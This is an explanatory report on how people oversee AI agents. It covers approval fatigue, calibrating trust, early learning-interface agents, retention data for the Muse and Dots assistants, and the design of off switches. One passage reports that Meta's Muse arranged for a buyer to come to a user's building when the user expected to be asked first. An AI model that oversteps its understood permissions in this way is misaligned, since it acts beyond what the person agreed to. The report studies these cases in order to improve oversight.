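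Usage data suggest that people may approve an agent's permission requests without reading them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests. That alone doesn't prove they aren't reading, because nearly all of the requests may be harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. They may read plans more carefully because a plan comes up once, in ordinary language, when they are still thinking about what they want. Plans may also be wrong more often than commands are.

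Anthropic directly tested how attentive people are to permission requests. In each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions, it replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people probably guard their own files more carefully. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automatic check. But neither point explains the decline within sessions, which suggests that each extra request makes the others less useful.

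Some users turn off approval requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent do everything without asking, sometimes because the alternative was hundreds of requests per session. In 31 reports, a few of them among those 80, the request was too obscure to judge. One agent asked to run a setup script, which looked routine, but approving it allowed any code the script contained. The reports cover only failures, so they don't show how often approvals prevented one.

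Clear wording isn't a complete solution. Yan's requests were in plain language and named the recipient, the data or the amount, and participants saw only a handful of them. People who had to approve every action still allowed 40% of the extra actions. Some of these approvals may have been sensible. For example, most people let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had asked for but many travelers would appreciate. But 35% let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, which is harder to explain.

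The people who wrote rules approved an even higher share, 67% of the extra actions they were asked about. Perhaps choosing "ask" made them feel they had already taken precautions. The comparison is not entirely fair, because they saw only the actions their rules sent to them, and Yan recruited some of this group later than the others. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until they were busiest. They chose "never" for only 16, and those rules blocked every extra action they covered.

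A deployer can suggest a few "never" rules at the start, for things like permanent deletion, and ask people to approve a whole plan instead of each step. Salerno and colleagues found that 77% of people check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests, so a short list of serious requests is more likely to get their attention.

Software can also do some of the checking. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, including 800 that the testers had approved, and its success rate didn't fall during a session. But those commands were chosen to be clearly dangerous, and a personal agent's mistakes are often harder to recognize, because a message to the wrong Anna looks just like a message to the right one. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

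## Matching users' trust to the agent's reliability

Users who approve an agent's actions without reading them are relying on the agent to be right. Whether they should depends on how often it is right and how much harm its mistakes do, and many users don't know either of these things.

### Trust, reliance and liking

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that researchers still build on, defines trust as a person's attitude that a system will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Expecting more than that is overtrust, and expecting less is distrust.

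Reliance is a behavior, and it doesn't always follow from trust. Lee and See point out that people may trust an automatic system but not use it, because they have no time to switch it on or setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Someone with a deadline in ten minutes may also send an agent's draft despite not trusting it.

Lee and See cite research in which computers that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this" appealed to dominant people, while those that used "Perhaps you should do this" appealed to submissive people. Neither phrase is evidence that the advice is good, so a deployer who asks users how much they enjoy an agent will learn little about whether they rely on it sensibly.

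Users' trust also has to be calibrated separately for each task. An agent may be excellent at finding flights and poor at reading visa rules, so a user who trusts it "quite a lot" for both will trust it too little with flights and too much with visa rules. Reliability also changes over time, and when a company updates the model, what users have learned about the agent can become out of date.

### What misuse and disuse cost

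Researchers still use the terms that Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley gave the two kinds of bad reliance in 1997: misuse, which is relying on automation too much, and disuse, which is relying on it too little. Misuse in this sense is usually an innocent result of assuming something false about the system. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) describes calibrated trust as a state in which neither misuse nor disuse occurs.

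Lee and See give examples of both too much trust and too little. When the automatic navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew didn't step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers, so the mills lost much of the benefit they had paid for.

Suppose an agent enters invoices into a small company's accounts and gets 90 out of 100 right. The bookkeeper needs five minutes to enter an invoice by hand, one minute to check the agent's entry, and five more to correct an error. An unchecked error takes an hour to resolve with the supplier. For simplicity, assume the bookkeeper never makes mistakes.

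| What the bookkeeper does | Time for 100 invoices |
|---|---|
| Enters everything by hand | 500 minutes |
| Accepts everything the agent enters | 600 minutes |
| Checks everything the agent enters | 150 minutes |
| Checks only the 20 foreign invoices | 125 minutes |

Working without the agent (disuse) takes 350 minutes longer than checking everything, and accepting everything (misuse) takes 450 minutes longer. The bookkeeper who accepts everything would therefore be better off without the agent, even though it is right 90% of the time.

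The last row assumes that nine of the ten errors are in foreign invoices. Checking the other 80 invoices would take 80 minutes and find one error, which would save only 55 minutes. A bookkeeper who knows where the agent fails therefore does better than one who knows only its overall accuracy.

The right amount of checking also depends on how much harm an error does. If a missed error took only five minutes to fix, accepting everything would take 50 minutes, and checking everything would take 100 minutes longer. The two methods would be equally fast if a missed error took 15 minutes to fix. So accepting a 90% reliable agent's work unread is misuse for invoices but may be sensible for filing newsletters.

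### Maes's learning agents

Maes's 1994 article on agents presents competence and trust as the two main problems in building one, according to Brandeis University's lecture notes, *Agents*. Maes and Kozierok had already proposed a solution in *Learning Interface Agents* (1993). They accepted Shneiderman's argument that an agent sophisticated and independent from the start would leave people feeling out of control. Their agent started with almost no knowledge and learned by watching its user, which gave the user time to learn how it made decisions.

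The agent recorded each situation and what the user did. For an email, the situation included the sender, the recipients, the words in the subject line and whether the user had replied. When a new message arrived, the agent found the most similar earlier ones, typically five, and predicted that the user would do the same again. It gave more weight to the details that had predicted the user's actions well. If messages from one mailing list nearly always went into the same folder, for example, the sender mattered more than the subject.

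The agent also calculated how confident it was in the prediction:

confidence = (1 − (a ÷ m) ÷ (b ÷ n)) × (m + n) ÷ 5

*m* is the number of close examples that support the prediction, and *a* is the distance to the nearest of them, so a small *a* means a very similar case. *n* and *b* are the corresponding number and distance for examples in which the user did something else. The last part of the formula lowers the confidence when the agent has found fewer than five examples that are similar enough.

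Suppose the user filed four of the five closest messages in the music folder, the nearest at a distance of 1, and deleted the fifth, at a distance of 2. The agent's confidence is then 0.875. A newer agent might find only three similar messages, two in the folder and one deleted, at the same distances. Its confidence would be 0.45.

The user set two thresholds for each kind of action. Above the "tell-me" threshold, the agent suggested the action. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acted without asking and listed what it had done in a report. With thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8, the experienced agent would file the message and the newer one would only suggest doing so. Users could set a higher "do-it" threshold for actions that were hard to reverse. *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings* (Kozierok and Maes, 1992) gives the example of a user who might let the calendar agent act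 alone only on meetings that were still some way off.

Horvitz's thresholds apply to a probability, but these apply to a measure of how closely a situation resembles earlier ones, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that the MIT agent is right 80% of the time. Users had to learn from experience what score was good enough. Maes and Kozierok suggested showing them a chart of the agent's right and wrong predictions, with its confidence in each. Few of today's products show anything as useful for deciding how much to trust an agent.

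The agents could also explain their guesses by pointing to earlier situations in which the user had done the same thing. If the calendar agent guessed wrong, it asked whether it had misjudged something specific, such as the organizer's importance to the user, and adjusted that rating.

Schiaffino (2006) describes the two-threshold scheme as the most common way for agents of this kind to decide what to do.

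### What the MIT agents showed

Maes's group tested seven calendar agents on several months' worth of meetings for simulated people. Kozierok and Maes explain that the researchers invented a professor, a director and six students, gave each of them preferences, and chose their answers to meeting requests accordingly. Maes and Kozierok report that all seven agents learned to make mostly correct predictions, with high confidence in most of the correct ones and low confidence in almost all of the wrong ones. The thresholds depend on this difference in confidence. Real people are less consistent than the simulated ones, and the researchers expected that agents would need longer to learn from them.

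*Collaborative Interface Agents*, another paper from the group, describes a more realistic test, in which the email agent handled the actual mail of two graduate students, about 100 messages each over three days. A new agent needed about 40 examples before it could consistently make suggestions, even with the "tell-me" threshold at only 0.1. It made several mistakes early on and several more near the end, when its user started doing something new.

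The researchers then let the new agent consult the other student's experienced one, after which the new agent could make accurate suggestions with high confidence from the first message. This removed the slow start, but it also weakened the argument for trust, because the slow start had given users time to get to know the agent.

Neither test measured trust. The results show that the agents' confidence became a useful guide to their accuracy, but not that people set the thresholds sensibly or relied on the agents more as the agents improved. In a 1995 *Wired* interview archived by Elon University, Maes said that trust "has to be earned, and that always takes time." Her claim is plausible, but the group's published tests don't establish it.

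Like the email agent that started with borrowed experience, LLM agents are competent on the first day, so nothing forces users to start small. A deployer who wants users to learn where an agent fails has to arrange for that, for instance by limiting the agent to suggestions at first.

### How people react to mistakes

If an agent is right 90% of the time, about 65% of users will have had at least one error after ten tasks, and 35% will have had none. The two groups have quite different evidence about the same product. Some of the first group will probably give up on the agent, and some of the second will conclude that it doesn't make mistakes.

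Experiments suggest that early errors greatly reduce users' trust. In 2003, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues had people look for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain, with help from an automatic detector. People expected the detector to be good at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable. Explaining why it might make mistakes restored their trust, even when the detector was unreliable.

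Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this reaction "algorithm aversion" in 2015. Their participants could earn a bonus for accurate forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and had to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, often their own. People who had watched the model at work were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it beat the person. They apparently judged the model more harshly than a human for mistakes of the same size.

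In experiments that Jennifer Logg and colleagues published in 2019, people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. These participants hadn't watched the algorithm fail, which probably explains much of the difference from studies in which people avoided algorithms. People seem to expect software to be accurate and then to judge it harshly when it isn't.

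In a later experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. An agent that leaves an editable draft gives users the same freedom. However, people's greater willingness to use the model doesn't mean they were better at catching its mistakes.

Lost trust can take a while to recover, as Oh and colleagues' scenarios showed, and a bad experience with one product can also affect people's view of the next. Memories of the paper clip probably put Xiao's participants off proactive help they hadn't tried. Chiara Longoni and colleagues found in 2023 that people who read about an algorithm's failure in one government office expected a different algorithm elsewhere to fail too. People generalized less from a human official's failure. Lee and See list reputation and gossip among the influences on trust,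 so one company's agent can lose users because of something another company's agent did.

### Mistakes that people don't notice

In all these experiments, people could see the mistakes. When a detector misses a soldier, the error is obvious once people learn the answer. An agent's mistakes are often much harder to see, because an invented museum in a well-written travel plan reads like a real one.

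Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, observed 31 people in the United States who had never used an AI agent, though 20 of them used generative AI daily or almost daily. They worked with OpenAI's Operator, which has since become part of ChatGPT agent, and Manus, a general-purpose agent. Each participant had 20 minutes for each of two tasks, drawn from a set of three: planning a three-day vacation, making slides for a talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. They said what they were thinking as they worked.

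Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one technical error, and many didn't realize anything had gone wrong. Operator generally froze without an error message. "I didn't realize it was failing," one participant said. Participants blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves, and some kept rewording their instructions until the interviewer stepped in. People who blame themselves for an agent's failure have no reason to trust it less.

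Even so, participants were generally impressed, including some who hadn't finished the task. Most combinations of task and agent scored above 70 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. Making slides with Manus scored highest, at 90.6, yet almost nobody who did so was ready to present the slides, because they had too much text or poor pictures. A company that had only the questionnaire wouldn't have known that people who liked the agent very much didn't rely on what it made.

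Some participants were wary of the agents. Some didn't want to give an agent their passwords. One planned to work out the trip by hand first and compare the results, and was suspicious of a rental car at $10 a day. Shome and colleagues conclude that agents "presume trust" before they have earned it. Operator, for example, repeatedly asked people to sign in to Google Slides before it had produced anything. "You have not even given me anything yet," one participant complained.

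Showing people more of the agent's work didn't solve the problem. Manus displays a running log of its actions, and several participants wanted to follow it, but the important steps went by too fast among lines such as "clicking element." Others ignored the log entirely. A log can help people judge how much to trust an agent only if they can read it and use it to notice when something has gone wrong.

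Twenty minutes with a new product is a poor guide to how people will rely on it later. The researchers also chose tasks they knew the agents could do, so participants saw the agents at close to their best.

### How oversight changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has data on much longer use, from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also stopped the agent more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is a stretch of work between one message from the user and the agent's next stop.)

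Anthropic argues that experienced users still supervise the agent, but in a different way. Beginners approve each step and so seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. If Anthropic is right, experienced users are doing roughly the same thing as the bookkeeper who checks only the foreign invoices.

The figures fit this explanation, but also others. People who distrust the agent are less likely to reach 750 sessions, so some of the increase may come from those users leaving rather than from anyone changing their mind. Experienced users may also give the agent harder work, which needs more correction. And people interrupt for reasons other than correcting the agent. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrected something in 32%, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck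 or doing too much. Some others happened because users already had what they needed.

Above all, the data don't measure how many mistakes each group missed. An experienced user who interrupts 9% of turns may be catching nearly every serious error or hardly any. Supervision was also lighter where the work was harder, which is worrying. Among businesses that build on Anthropic's models, some kind of human involvement was apparent in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Approving every step of a long task is impractical, but a long task also gives an agent more chances to go wrong.

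Claude Code provided some of the oversight itself by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. These pauses help only if they come at the right moments, which Anthropic says it can't confirm.

Less reassuringly, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without approval. Many of these rules were far broader than they looked. For instance, a rule that allows any Python command in practice lets the agent do almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. Someone who writes that rule to avoid a few tedious approval requests may believe they have given only narrow permission. This is misuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, and it can happen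 to people who know a lot about software.

Both sets of figures come from a company that sells more of its product when people let it work alone, and they mostly concern programmers. People who use a personal agent for shopping and email may change in other ways, and they have no test suite to catch the agent's mistakes.

### Explanations and displayed confidence

Most of the evidence suggests that explaining an agent's answers does little to correct too much or too little trust in it. In a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 308 people answered factual questions with help from a language model. Explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, right or wrong. Two decades earlier, Dzindolet's participants reacted in much the same way to an explanation of the detector's errors.

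Longer explanations can lead users to trust an agent too much. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people who read language models' usual explanations overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

The MIT agents' explanations were easier to check than a language model's because they pointed to particular things the user had done, and the user could judge from memory whether the comparison was fair. A language model generates its explanation the same way it generates its answer, so a model that can write a convincing wrong answer can also write a convincing reason for it.

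Explanations help when they give people something to check. In Kim's study, participants relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. For an agent that books travel, a link to the airline's baggage rules should be more useful than a paragraph about why the fare is a good choice.

Expressing doubt can also help. Shome and colleagues cite an experiment in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when it expressed uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues found that people became better at judging which answers were right when the wording of the model's explanations reflected its confidence. The experiment in *Is That Clear?* showed that clarifying questions can have the opposite effect.

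Confidence scores are useful only if they separate good results from bad ones. If the invoice agent marked every entry "90% confident" and 90% of them were correct, the bookkeeper still wouldn't know which ones to check. If it marked the domestic invoices "99%" and the foreign ones "55%", the scores would be just as accurate on average, and the bookkeeper wouldn't need to check the 80 domestic entries.

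### Too much and too little trust in one product

Users of the Office Assistant mostly relied on it too little, or at least less than Microsoft hoped, and they often had good reason to switch it off. With LLM agents, the greater danger is probably that people will trust them too much, because the agents are usually right and sound just as confident when they're wrong. But some people will still stop using an agent after an early mistake, and others will never give it a task that it does well.

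Too much trust in an agent and too little can cancel out in a company's statistics. Suppose two people each receive 90 right results and 10 wrong ones. One accepts 89 of the right results and 9 of the wrong ones. The other accepts 45 of the right results and 1 of the wrong ones. Together they accept 72% of the agent's results, which looks like healthy skepticism, although one of them hardly checks anything and the other throws away half of the good work. To tell them apart, a deployer needs to know how often each person accepts right results and how often they accept wrong ones.

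Where nobody knows which results were wrong, a deployer has to go by less direct signs, and each has an innocent explanation as well.

| Sign | Problem it suggests | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| People redo work the agent got right | Disuse | The work was correct but not to their taste |
| People stop giving the agent a task it does well | Disuse | They no longer have that task |
| People turn off suggestions | Disuse | The suggestions came at bad times |
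| People approve requests faster than they could read them | Misuse | The requests were routine and harmless |
| People find errors weeks later, or a client finds them | Misuse | The error was too subtle for a reasonable check |
| People give the agent very broad permissions | Misuse | It works on copies, where mistakes do no harm |

The same person can show signs from both halves of the table. A developer may let an agent run any command it likes and still rewrite every email it drafts. This may be good judgment if the agent's commands run where they can't do damage and its emails are poor.

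Telling everyone that the agent has improved may bring back people who gave up on it, but it also encourages those who already accept too much of its work. A general warning that it can make mistakes may drive away cautious users. Specific information can help both groups. If the bookkeepers learn that the agent gets nearly half of the foreign invoices wrong and almost none of the domestic ones, the one who enters everything by hand can stop doing so for domestic invoices, and the one who accepts everything knows to check the 20 foreign ones.

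## Testing, releasing and withdrawing an assistant

### What Microsoft's tests missed

Microsoft tested the Office Assistant thoroughly before releasing it. Sinofsky writes in Hardcore Software that the work began in early 1994, almost three years before Office 97 went on sale, and was the most intensive usability testing the team had done on a feature. Staff flew to Japan and Europe to repeat tests to see whether people there reacted differently. They tested how large the Assistant should be, how much noise it should make and how often it should appear. People who tried it behind one-way glass or in focus groups often praised it.

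Sinofsky helped to build the feature and gives no figures, but the claim is believable, because people can sincerely praise an assistant in a test and hate it a year later. A test user might write one letter and see the letter prompt once, for the first time. An office worker who wrote five letters a day could see it about 1,200 times a year. Test users also had no boss waiting for the document, so losing a few seconds to the assistant didn't matter to them.

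Praise is also a poor predictor of whether people will use an assistant. Some of the technical people who saw the Assistant told Microsoft that it wasn't for them but might help others. A survey could count that answer as favorable even though the person giving it plans to switch the feature off.

Others in this technical audience wanted to turn it off immediately. Sinofsky came to see them as "gatekeepers" whom a feature has to get past. The Assistant imitated the office expert, who was the kind of user most likely to dislike it and presumably the person others asked how to get rid of it.

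The questions Sinofsky lists are all about how to build the Assistant. He doesn't mention a test that compared people using Office with and without it. The results of such a test would have been the most useful thing to know before turning the Assistant on for everyone.

People may predict that they'll dislike an assistant they would in fact like. In Xiao's study, most participants who hadn't tried unrequested suggestions didn't want them, but most who received them were pleased. A deployer therefore has to observe how people use an assistant in their own work over several weeks. Because this exposes users to the assistant's mistakes, it makes sense to start with an agent that can't take any actions and give it more freedom at each stage.

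### From silent running to a wider release

In **silent running**, the agent works on real data and records what it would have done, but takes no action and shows the user nothing. LookOut had an early version of this for individual users. Horvitz explains that in manual mode, it could mark its icon whenever it would have acted. A company can collect the same information from many people and compare it with what they then did.

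Suppose an email agent would have offered to create 200 appointments in a week. Users created 60 of those themselves, plus 40 that the agent missed. So 30% of its offers would have matched an appointment users created, and it would have caught 60% of their appointments.

Neither figure shows how people would have reacted. Someone who didn't create an appointment may have forgotten about the meeting, in which case an offer counted as a false alarm would have been the most useful. Silent running can't measure annoyance either, because the agent hasn't interrupted anyone. Silent running is also a poor test of long plans. If a plan involves writing to a hotel, the message is never sent and the hotel never replies, so nobody learns what the agent would have done next.

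Silent running is most useful for finding harmful actions, such as a payment to the wrong company. But even if reviewers find no serious mistakes in 300 recorded actions, the true rate could still be about 1 in 100, because an agent with that rate has a 5% chance of making none in 300 actions. If it took ten actions a day for each of a million people, it would make about 100,000 serious mistakes a day.

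**A small opt-in release.** The agent now makes offers and acts for volunteers, within tight limits. OpenAI released Dots in roughly this way, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). From September, only subscribers paying $100 a month could use it. OpenAI called them "really eager early adopters" and worked with them to make Dots more reliable, then opened it to $20 subscribers on December 2. OpenAI also delayed the wider release because Dots was expensive to run.

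Enthusiasts are good at finding faults and patient with them, but they can't show whether other people will want the product. They might love an agent that confuses people who don't know what to ask of it. Microsoft had the reverse problem, as technical users disliked the Assistant but beginners were more likely to welcome it.

The product may also change between the two groups. In November, OpenAI began sending some of Dots' tasks to models that use less computing power than GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the launch, so the $20 subscribers get a different agent from the one the first users tried in September. It may be better, since some of the models are newer, but a deployer who changes the model should repeat the silent running to find out.

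In a field trial, a randomly chosen group of ordinary users has the agent for several weeks while another group has it switched off. The comparison should include everyone who received the agent, even those who gave up on it. Suppose 700 of 1,000 people keep the agent and save 30 minutes a week each, while the other 300 each lose 20 minutes a week to its mistakes until they switch it off. The average saving while all 1,000 have it is 15 minutes a week, but a company that counts only the people who kept it will report 30.

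The trial has to last long enough for the work to repeat. In four weeks, an agent that handles monthly invoices will process only one set, and its users will hardly have time to tire of it.

Even after a wider release, the deployer can leave the agent switched off for a small random group for some months, because boredom and careless approval develop slowly. Before the release, it should also decide what would make it withdraw the agent, such as a certain share of people turning off its suggestions in the first month. Sinofsky mentions Microsoft's reputation for needing three versions to get something right. A company like that can easily treat a bad result for the first version as a reason to build the second.

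### When acceptance rises and time saved falls

A deployer can start measuring acceptance, dismissals and undo times during the opt-in release. Switch-offs and retention (the share of people who come back after a given time) are more informative in the field trial, where the users aren't all volunteers.

| Measure | What it seems to show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | People want what the agent offers | It also rises when people stop reading the offers |
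| Dismissals | The offers are unwanted | People dismiss good offers at bad moments, and ignore bad ones without dismissing them |
| Time to undo | How quickly people notice mistakes | It leaves out mistakes that nobody has noticed |
| Switch-offs | How many people have had enough | Some can't find the switch, and others mute the app on their phone instead |
| Retention | People find the agent worth keeping | They may come back for another feature, or because a notification called them back |

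The time users take to undo an agent's mistakes can be badly misleading. If an agent makes ten wrong changes and its user reverses four within a minute but never sees the other six, the company's data will make it look as if people correct mistakes in under a minute. To find the missed mistakes, someone has to check a random sample of the actions that nobody reversed.

Acceptance rates are the most tempting measure because an agent produces them constantly. Suppose a company retrains its agent so that people will accept more of its offers. The agent stops offering to do difficult jobs, such as sorting out an expense claim, and makes more small offers, such as archiving a newsletter. This is one person's week before and after the change, if reading an offer takes 30 seconds and correcting a mistake takes ten minutes:

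| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Offers | 50 | 100 |
| Offers accepted | 20 (40%) | 60 (60%) |
| Time saved by each accepted offer | 5 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| Total time saved | 100 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Time spent reading offers | 25 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Time spent correcting mistakes | 10 minutes (1 mistake) | 30 minutes (3 mistakes) |
| Net time saved | 65 minutes | 10 minutes |

The agent now saves the person less than a sixth as much time, even though the acceptance rate rises by half and they accept three times as many offers. A company that tracked only acceptance would see the change as an improvement. Lower accuracy doesn't explain the drop in time saved, since the agent gets one accepted task in 20 wrong in both weeks.

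The acceptance rate can also rise because users who accept few offers leave. Suppose half of an agent's 100 users accept 60% of its offers and the other half accept 20%, for an average of 40%. If 25 people from the second group switch it off, the remaining users' average is 47%, even though nobody likes the agent more than before.

### Defaults and off switches

The team decided to give the Office Assistant an off switch as it faced hostile reactions, and Sinofsky describes this as a "very difficult decision." The character was on by default in Office 97, off by default in Office XP, and absent from Office 2007.

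People who dislike an assistant that is on by default have to find the setting to turn it off, but if it is off by default, the people who would benefit have to learn that it exists. Having it off is a particular problem when the assistant is meant to show beginners features they don't know about, because beginners rarely explore settings. By turning the Assistant off by default, Office XP probably took it away from many new users who would have liked it.

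A default can also change over time. Microsoft could have left the Assistant on for each person's first month and then asked once whether to keep it. That would have suited a helper that was most useful to beginners, and Microsoft would have learned how many people wanted to keep it after trying it.

People have to choose the agents of 2026 more deliberately. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) reports that Muse is for people aged 18 and over, who have to sign up for it. The reviewer in TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data* then had to decide whether to let it read an inbox, and agreed with some trepidation. Muse found an important message that the reviewer had missed, and the reviewer wrote the reply with Muse, which then sent it.

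But people who choose an assistant may not want every kind of help it offers. According to TechRadar, Muse constantly looks for ways to help once it is running. Someone who signed up to have it watch for cheap flights may not have wanted reminders about unanswered messages. Separate switches for different kinds of suggestion let people keep the useful ones, which Word's single setting for tips didn't allow.

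Some of the new agents also have limits on what they may do alone. A Chinese article for investors, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI现场翻车，发布个人AI助手Dots迎战Meta Muse，但是*, reports that Dots asks for approval at key points. It adds that Meta's version of Muse for small businesses won't send messages, publish posts or buy anything without approval.

Users who loosen some of an assistant's limits may not understand what they have agreed to. EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) describes how Matt Robb, who was selling a keyboard in Toronto, let Muse answer messages on Facebook Marketplace without asking him each time. Muse arranged for a buyer to pick up the keyboard, but Robb had expected it to check again before anyone came to the building. David Singleton, a Meta executive, said a review found no breach of the company's privacy controls.

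Both may be right, since the permission may have worked as Meta designed it, and Robb could reasonably think that answering messages didn't include inviting a stranger to the building. Measures such as acceptance and retention would not reveal this kind of misunderstanding. A deployer can look for it during the opt-in release by asking people, before they grant a permission, which of several actions they think it allows.

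Switching off an AI agent is also more complicated than switching off Microsoft Office's paper clip assistant. If someone stops an AI travel agent after it has bought a new ticket but before it has canceled the old one, they own two tickets. The agent may also still have access to their email and a list of standing instructions. Deleting the agent's app from a phone doesn't by itself stop a program that runs in a company's cloud.

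An off switch should therefore pause everything at once, list unfinished jobs, and let the user withdraw access to each account. The deployer should test it by using it during real jobs. Like spending limits, these controls belong in the software around the agent.

A company that withdraws an agent altogether should also give users enough notice to make other arrangements, and a readable list of what the agent was doing for them. When Office XP turned the paper clip off, people could carry on typing. But if a company shuts down an agent that checks for unpaid invoices, the user may not notice for months that the checks have stopped.

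### How many people use Muse and Dots

More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts in its first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). According to the research firm Sensor Tower, only 11 other apps had reached 10 million US downloads within 40 days. Mendes (2026) reports in *Meta’s Muse app tops 10 million US downloads in 40 days* that ChatGPT's app had 3.7 million after 40 days, although people could already use ChatGPT in a browser when the app came out.

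Advertising explains some of this. Sensor Tower estimated that Muse accounted for 39% of Meta's advertising spending in the first weeks of October, up from 23% in September. People who install an app because of an advertisement may not keep it.

The number of regular users is much smaller, and it depends on what counts as use. A few weeks after the launch, Meta's internal data showed more than 3 million people giving Muse at least one prompt a week, and more than 4 million using it in some way, according to The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. Roughly a quarter of weekly users, then, hadn't asked it for anything. Because Muse is proactive, they may have been happily reading its suggestions, or they may have opened the app only to clear a notification. With an ordinary chatbot, the same figures would suggest that they had lost interest.

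EconoTimes reports that about 2.5 million people were using Muse each day by October 16. *Here be dragons* (Loosemore, 2026), a blog post by a former *Wired* editor, puts the average purchase through Muse at $200. According to the post, Meta won't expand Muse fully until it costs a tenth as much to run. The number of users may therefore partly reflect how many Meta can afford to serve.

Forlini's report on the wider release of Dots includes no comparable figures. Dots is part of ChatGPT, so outsiders can't estimate its use from downloads. Microsoft had a similar problem in 1997. The Assistant came with Office, so good sales of Office didn't show that people liked the Assistant.

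Retention is the best evidence about Muse. The table compares the earlier estimates from EconoTimes with later ones from Sensor Tower and the bank Morgan Stanley, taken from a Chinese financial news report, 金融界's *机构：过去30天Muse全球日均下载量接近翻倍，全球覆盖超7亿用户* (2026).

| | After 7 days | After 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| Muse, early estimates | 30% | 23% |
| Muse, December 4 | 45% | 37% |
| Average for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok | 19% | 16% |
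| Facebook | 43% | 38% |

These are good figures for a new app, and the improvement since September is large. They show that many people don't immediately reject a proactive agent. But Meta had expanded Muse from one country to eight by December, so the improvement may partly reflect different users as well as a better product. The comparison with chatbots is also biased toward Muse, because its messages give people more reasons to open the app.

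Two weeks is too short to show whether people will keep an assistant. Siegler observes that many people come to these agents with one idea to try, perhaps a friend's suggestion, and are left with "little more than a demo". Siegler expects Muse to last, whereas OpenAI's video app Sora was fun but did not.

The December figures are consistent with either outcome. Between day 7 and day 14, the share of people still using Muse fell by about 18%, to 37%. It would be about 5% after 12 weeks if it kept falling at that weekly rate, but would stay at 37% if the decline stopped on day 14. Muse had been available for less than three months when Sensor Tower and Morgan Stanley made these estimates, while Microsoft took more than four years to turn the Office Assistant off by default.

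Meta could learn more from the people who keep Muse but turn off its suggestions, because they want the agent but don't want it to act unprompted. None of these published figures shows how many people do this.
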